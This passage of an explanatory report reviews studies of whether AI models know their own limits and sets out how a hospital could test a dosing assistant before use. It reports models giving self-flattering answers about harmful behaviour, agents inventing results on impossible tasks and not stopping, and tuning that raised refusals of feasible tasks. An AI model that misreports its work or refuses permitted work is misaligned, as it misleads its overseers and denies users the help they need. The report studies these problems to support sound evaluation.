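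It's also unclear how well the router chose which parts to send away. According to Wang, the model would have failed on 61% of those parts. Without routing, models failed on about 64% of the parts they attempted, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Other averages favor routing more, with models succeeding on 36% of attempted parts without it and 46% with it.

### Weaknesses in MIRROR's data

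Several of MIRROR's figures are inconsistent. The drop from 0.600 to 0.143 is a 76% reduction, but an appendix table using the same definition of a weak domain shows a drop from 0.516 to 0.242, or 53%. The highest confident failure rate without help is 0.937 in the text but 1.000, for DeepSeek-V3, in the main table. The second set of combined tasks covers 16 models in the text, but the results table lists 12. In one analysis of the routing experiment, failed requests left 28% of the data missing, and counting the missing answers as wrong reduced the effect of routing to about 55%.

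The accuracy scores also look unreliable. On freely worded answers, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 42.6%, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion scored 39.2%. A much larger model from nearly the same generation should do better, so the marking software may have missed many right answers. These scores determine which domains count as weak, so errors in them would also affect the routing.

MIRROR has one author, Wang, and no other research group has repeated its experiments, though five people checked 600 labels and mostly agreed. Language models wrote the questions, and Wang had not finished checking the answers to the 597 two-part tasks. Most of the tested models were old by the time of the release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary one. MIRROR is useful for its range of tests and its evidence of overconfidence on combined tasks, but these limitations make the exact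 size of its effects doubtful.

### Is the prediction about this model at all?

A model's prediction that it will fail may be based on its own limits, or only on how hard the task is for AI systems in general. Barkan and colleagues' contracts can't distinguish between these explanations. Every model had solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so a model could have made perfect choices without any information specific to itself.

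In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked a model how it would behave and, as a control, asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the model's answer about itself is no more accurate than the general one, it gives no evidence of self-knowledge.

The study tested twelve model configurations (nine base models and three more run with reasoning on) on nine kinds of behavior, such as abandoning a right answer under pressure. For one of these, capability, the models predicted how often they would answer correctly in different subjects. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

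| Basis of the prediction | All nine behaviors | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description only, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.83 |

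Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Averaging many models' answers reduces noise, which may explain part of the average's advantage over a single model's answer. A fairer comparison matches each model's answers with its own behavior and with each other model's behavior. These correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively, so a model's answers described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

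For capability, there was little self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{pool}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r_pool* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This share was only about 4% for capability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was much larger for some other behaviors, up to about 97% for following policies while acting as an agent. The failure to find self-knowledge is more informative there.

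An accurate prediction based on a task's general difficulty can still help a user decide what to delegate. It is least useful when the model differs from others, for example after a company has fine-tuned it for tax law. Asking a model about AI in general may also produce less inflated estimates than asking it about itself, since models predicted higher capability scores for themselves than for a generic agent. Their answers about harmful behaviors were also more flattering to themselves, averaging 15 points lower than their answers about AI in general.

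### Knowledge boundaries in AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, two of which concern confidence. Both confidence tests use the same 453 hard questions, from graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam. In one, the model answers and then states its confidence, and its score is 1 minus its calibration error. In the other, the model answers, and then the researchers ask it in a separate conversation whether it can answer the question correctly. Because the model can't see its earlier answer, this is close to an advance estimate. Its score is the share of questions on which its yes or no matches whether its answer was correct.

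This second score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and always replies "no" scores 80%, although its replies don't distinguish one question from another. The test also pools mathematics, physics, chemistry and social science, so a good overall score could hide a subject in which the model constantly mispredicts its own success.

The lowest-scoring of three groups of people did 50.6% better than the median model on overall self-awareness. But that measure combines knowing the limits of one's knowledge with recognizing one's own writing, and Li and colleagues fixed the human score for recognizing writing at 100% after a pilot. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better people are at predicting whether they can answer a question.

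### Tasks that can't be done

Tasks that no system could do make it easier to check whether an agent should have declined. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (October 2026), Chen, Hayashi and colleagues paired feasible tasks with impossible versions. For instance, an agent might have to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Some obstacles were visible at the start, while others appeared only after the agent began work. Testing both versions catches agents that refuse too often or too rarely.

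The researchers gave GPT-5.5 tasks in a computer terminal and in online retail. On 64 impossible terminal tasks, it identified the obstacle 84.4% of the time. The full standard also required it to stop, give the right reason and not invent a result, and it met that standard only 40.6% of the time. Like MIRROR, this result suggests that an agent can recognize a limit without acting on it, though the stricter standard accounts for some of the gap between the two rates.

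The two studies treat outside control differently. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the surrounding software wrote the refusal for 53 of the 64 tasks, and the agent got no credit for any of them. This is the right rule for measuring what the agent knows, but a user who cares only about the result might still want the software to step in, as it does in MIRROR.

Chen and colleagues then searched for better prompts and control software without retraining the model. When they selected only for correct refusals, the full-standard score on the terminal tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On new retail tasks, the same approach left the score at 25%, while success on possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A version selected for both correct refusals and success on possible tasks kept success at 59.4% and scored 31.3% on the impossible tasks. These retail results come from one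 run on 32 tasks of each kind, so the six-point gain could be due to chance.

Before the search, GPT-5.5's estimates of whether a task could be done had an AUROC of 0.89 on terminal tasks and 0.63 on retail tasks. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, but a user who had seen only the terminal result would have expected the retail estimates to be more reliable than they were. Every task was either blocked for all agents or open to all of them, so the design can't show whether an agent knows which possible tasks are beyond its own abilities.

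### What the designs can show across domains

| Study | Estimate before the attempt | Domains | Control for general knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Yes | Programming | No |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Yes | Programming | No |
| Wang | Mainly on combined tasks | Eight, compared | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Yes | Nine behaviors, including accuracy by subject | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Nearly, in a separate conversation | Several subjects, pooled | No |
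| Chen and colleagues | Of whether a task is possible | Terminal and retail | Not needed for its question |

A stronger test of self-knowledge across domains would combine these features. Researchers could ask two models to estimate their chances of success on legal and programming tasks before attempting them, then keep only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If each model gave higher estimates to the tasks that only it solved, general knowledge of what AI systems find hard couldn't explain the difference. If both models did this in programming but not in law, their self-knowledge would depend on the domain.

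## How to test a system in a new domain before high-stakes use

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published a test on close to 40,000 admissions at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, as the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports.

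The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. In just 7% of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged a case that doctors had not treated in time.

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and left out scores from after a clinician intervened.

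In a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, the model's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis and to 0.53 for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up the doctors' suspicions from the records. The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

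In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had done the extra training. For each health system, the study found the score, from 0 to 100, at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

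| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but a cut-off from one site would have been badly wrong at another. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally.

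### Setting the cut-off from costs

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer ward staff's questions about adult drug doses. When the model's confidence is below a cut-off, the software withholds the answer and sends the question to a pharmacist.

The hospital first has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer brings a benefit *B*, a wrong one does harm *C*, and withholding counts as zero, then answering is worthwhile only if

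$$pB-(1-p)C>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the cut-off is 19/20, or 95%. At 99 times, it is 99%. The hospital may therefore need a higher cut-off for insulin than for antacids.

Withholding is rarely worth exactly zero. If its value is *D*, the cut-off becomes (*C* + *D*)/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1 and *C* = 19, a pharmacist whose help is worth 0.5 raises the cut-off to 97.5%. At night, when no pharmacist is on duty and delay does harm, *D* might be −1, which lowers the cut-off to 90%.

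The same rule can justify acting on much weaker evidence. A false sepsis alert mostly wastes staff time, so alerts that are right 12% of the time are worthwhile if a true alert does at least 7.3 times as much good as a false one does harm. But a true alert does little good if the doctors are already treating the patient.

The hospital can work out the cut-off in only a few meetings, but *B*, *C* and *D* are judgments, and no test can show that they are correct. The formula also requires calibrated confidence, so if the model is overconfident, the hospital has to correct the model's percentages or set a higher cut-off.

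### Collecting local cases

The best source of test questions is the hospital's own record of what staff have asked its pharmacists. A random sample shows the real mix of questions, including misspelled drug names and missing weights. The hospital should add questions of rare but dangerous types and analyze those separately, so they don't distort the overall figures.

The test should also include questions just outside the intended scope, which the system should decline to answer. Testers can write these by changing one detail of a question the system should answer, such as the patient's age from 40 years to 4 months. Other examples are questions about a pregnant patient or a drug the hospital doesn't stock.

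Pharmacists should write down the correct answers before they see the model's, because a fluent answer may sway them. Two pharmacists should answer each question separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If the hospital instead treats the dose the doctor prescribed as the correct answer, the test will reward the model for repeating doctors' mistakes.

The sepsis studies show how much this step matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals against three official definitions of sepsis. The last column shows how many alerts were right at the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

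| Definition | Encounters that count as sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, used to grade hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used in public health | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model and the patients were the same in every row. Someone who wants the best ranking of patients would pick the result for SEP-1, and someone worried about false alarms would pick the one for Sepsis-3. A hospital should therefore choose its definition of sepsis before it sees the results.

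A test can't detect some errors because of how it defines the outcome. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which counts only patients who received both a culture and antibiotics. A case that both the doctors and the model overlooked is therefore not recorded as a miss.

A dosing test can also miss mistakes that the model shares with the pharmacists who wrote the answers. If the model and the pharmacists disagree, somebody will look again and may find that the pharmacists were wrong, but nobody will look again if they agree on a wrong answer. If the pharmacists' answers are wrong 2% of the time, the test can't establish that the model's error rate is below 1% without better answers to compare it with. The problem is worse for questions on which experts reasonably disagree, such as whether to reduce a dose for a frail patient. The hospital can record a range of acceptable doses for these questions,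 or decide that the system shouldn't answer them.

### How many answers to check

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen answers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the error rate is below *e* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-e)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For an error rate below 5%, *n* is 59, and for one below 1%, it is 299. Only answers above the cut-off count towards *n*, because those are the ones hospital staff will see. Every error raises the number required.

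| Errors found | Answers needed to support a rate below 5% | Answers needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The hospital has to decide in advance how many answers to test. If it keeps adding answers after each error until the system passes, it gives a bad system extra chances to pass. It also has to test the system on different answers from the ones it used to choose the cut-off.

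A good system often fails a small test. A system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of giving 59 right answers in a row. If the hospital checks 181 answers and allows four errors, the test is just as strict about the 5% limit, but the 2% system passes 70% of the time.

These numbers apply to one kind of question at a time. Suppose the hospital checks 299 answers and finds no errors, but only 12 of them concern infusion rates, the speed at which a drug enters a vein. For infusion rates, the test supports only the claim that the error rate is below 22%.

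Testing several types separately raises the chance that at least one unacceptable type passes by luck. With five types, each tested on 59 answers, that chance can be as high as 22%. Checking 90 answers of each type, with no errors allowed, lowers that maximum to 5%. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes on every question, the 450 answers take 150 hours in total. Strong models make few errors, so most of this work will go into confirming right answers.

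A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate just above the cut-off. Suppose that, of the answers above the cut-off, the 20% closest to it have an error rate of 20% and the other 80% have an error rate of 0.5%. The overall error rate is 4.4%, which meets the 5% limit. But with *B* = 1 and *C* = 19, each answer in the weaker group loses 3 units on average. Withholding that group would raise the average gain from 0.12 to 0.72 units per question. The hospital should therefore also report the error rate just above the cut-off.

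### Leaving out each type of question in turn

Staff will eventually ask a type of question that the hospital didn't think to test. To estimate how well its confidence cut-off will work on such questions, the hospital can sort its checked questions into types, fit the cut-off on all but one type, test it on the type left out, and repeat this for every type. It should use at least two ways of measuring confidence, because a model's confidence in one format is a poor guide to its confidence in another.

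The invented results below are for 100 questions of each type. The hospital measured stated confidence and also agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Type left out of fitting | Stated confidence: answered | Stated confidence: wrong | Agreement: answered | Agreement: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard doses | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 85 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Doses in kidney disease | 75 | 3 (4.0%) | 65 | 2 (3.1%) |
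| Drug interactions | 70 | 3 (4.3%) | 60 | 3 (5.0%) |
| Infusion rates | 85 | 17 (20.0%) | 45 | 2 (4.4%) |
| Switching between drugs | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 70 | 3 (4.3%) |
| All five | 400 | 26 (6.5%) | 325 | 12 (3.7%) |

The averages, 6.5% and 3.7%, are closer together than the worst cases, 20% and 5%. A cut-off on stated confidence, fitted on the other four question types, lets through 17 wrong infusion rates. Agreement is safer for an unfamiliar type of question, although the system then answers fewer questions and costs more to run.

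These figures are good enough only for choosing between the two methods. With three errors in 60 answers, the true error rate for drug interactions could be as high as about 12%. After choosing the agreement method, the hospital should refit the cut-off on all five types and run the larger test on fresh questions.

Five types are also a small sample of everything staff might ask. Even if the next new type is no more unusual than these five, the system has a one-in-six chance of doing worse on it than on any of them.

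### Running silently beside existing practice

In a silent run, the system answers real questions as they arrive, but nobody on the wards sees its answers. Pharmacists keep answering the questions, and the hospital later compares their answers with the system's. The system's mistakes don't endanger patients, and the test uses real inputs, which are often messier than a prepared set.

Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's second version this way at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with such results could switch the system on in the emergency department alone.

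A silent run can also show whether a prediction comes early enough to be useful. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition. They write in their discussion that performance didn't fall significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is true under this definition for blood cultures and antibiotics but not for lactate tests.

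The second version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within that hour and had no result yet, so the AUROC of 0.82 doesn't cover them.

The hospital should do the silent run before staff come to depend on the system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already relied on the alerts. Live alerts can distort the test because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct.

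The main difficulty is the time it takes to collect enough answers. If staff ask 100 dosing questions a week and the system answers 65 of them, collecting 299 answers takes about five weeks. If only five of the 100 are about infusion rates and the system answers 45% of those, collecting 90 answers takes 40 weeks. The hospital may have to add old questions to the test, or not use the system for infusion rates.

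A silent run also can't show how people will respond to the answers. Dutta and colleagues warn that good results in a silent run don't necessarily mean patients will benefit. Nurses might stop checking doses once the system does it for them, or ignore the system because it withholds too many answers. To find out, the hospital can start with a single ward where a pharmacist approves each answer before anyone acts on it.

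### Detecting questions outside the tested domain

The test results apply only to questions like those in the test, so the software has to detect questions that are different. Simple rules can catch many of these, such as questions about a patient under 18 or a drug that isn't on the tested list. For less obvious cases, the software can measure how closely a question resembles the tested ones and withhold the answer if none is similar enough.

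Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are out of scope. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will flag 83 questions, 45 of them correctly. Pharmacists will have to answer 38 questions that the system could have handled, and five out-of-scope questions will get through. Whether five is acceptable depends on how well the system answers such questions, which is another reason to include them in the test.

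A detector can't use information that the question leaves out. "What is the usual dose of gentamicin?" looks the same whether the patient is an adult or an infant. The software can solve this by requiring an age and weight. A detector also can't identify when a guideline has changed, so somebody has to keep track of new guidelines and retest the affected drugs.

### Checking after launch and after updates

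After launch, a pharmacist can check a random sample of 20 answers each week. A single error in a week is weak evidence of a problem, since a system with an error rate of 1% will produce at least one error in 18% of weeks. The hospital could instead investigate if it finds three or more errors in 80 answers over four weeks. This would happen about 5% of the time at an error rate of 1%, and 77% of the time if the rate had risen to 5%. Waiting for four weeks of results can delay an investigation by up to a month, during which staff may act on wrong answers.

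Staff reports are useful, but they can't replace the random sample. Staff can only report the errors they notice, and the most dangerous wrong doses look normal.

A new version of the model needs a new test, even if the developer calls it an improvement. The hospital can run its stored questions through both versions and mark only the answers that changed or moved above the cut-off. If the update changed 20 of 299 answers, this takes a small fraction of the original work. The hospital still needs some new questions, because the stored ones may be out of date or may have leaked into the new model's training data.

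The hospital also has to know when the model has been updated. Dutta and colleagues kept the model version and settings fixed throughout their study. A hospital that uses a model over the internet needs a contract that lets it do the same, or at least guarantees notice of changes.

### What the rules require

Several sets of rules tie a system's approval or assessment to a stated purpose. The most detailed advice on limits is in *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It asks organizations to document the system's intended purpose, scope and "knowledge limits", and to show that the system works in conditions similar to those where they will use it. It also asks them to document how far results generalize beyond the conditions of development, and to provide evidence that the system can "fail safely" when it goes beyond its knowledge limits.

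NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance that accompanies the framework, says more bluntly that current systems "do not transfer well" outside their training environment, so local evaluations and continuous monitoring will be necessary. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC (unrelated to Epic Systems), lists more of this advice, including keeping a log of every attempt to use a system beyond its range of validity. The current framework, which NIST is revising, sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say how many cases to test, so an organization can follow it and still run a test that is too small.

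The European Union's binding AI Act, as published in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for that purpose and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties itself, as might a hospital that turns an ordinary chatbot into a dosing tool.

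Most of these duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices belong to the later group and remain subject to both the AI Act and device law, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

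Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so developers still have no official European standard for measuring accuracy under the Act.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices for a stated intended use, and a major change in that use requires a new submission. But under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a regulator has reviewed its dosing assistant.

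Even an approved purpose can be too broad to rely on. "Supports decisions about drug dosing" could cover both standard doses and infusion rates, even though error rates for the two were very different in the invented test.

### Showing users where the system is reliable

Once the hospital has results for each type of question, it can show them to staff next to the system's answers. The display might read "no errors in 90 checked answers" for standard doses and "not tested" for infants' doses. A single overall figure would encourage staff to trust answers about infants' doses because of the results for standard doses.

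Evidence that such displays work is limited. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system made people's beliefs about its reliability more accurate but had little effect on whether they were willing to take its advice. If ward staff respond the same way, a display won't prevent bad decisions by itself, and withholding unreliable answers will protect patients better.

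Mehrotra and colleagues also describe a 2008 test by Wang and a colleague of a device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. People who knew the device's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't. The review treats this as a sign of appropriate reliance, but more reliance is an improvement only if people follow the device when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

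In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, people who learned that the AI was overconfident also rejected more of its correct advice, which is a further reason for caution. None of these three studies is described as giving people separate reliability figures for different tasks.

A hospital could test its own display during training by randomly assigning nurses to see either the figures for each type of question or only the overall figure. Both groups would then judge the same answers, some of them deliberately wrong. If the detailed display works, the nurses who see it will catch more of the wrong infusion rates without rejecting more of the correct standard doses.
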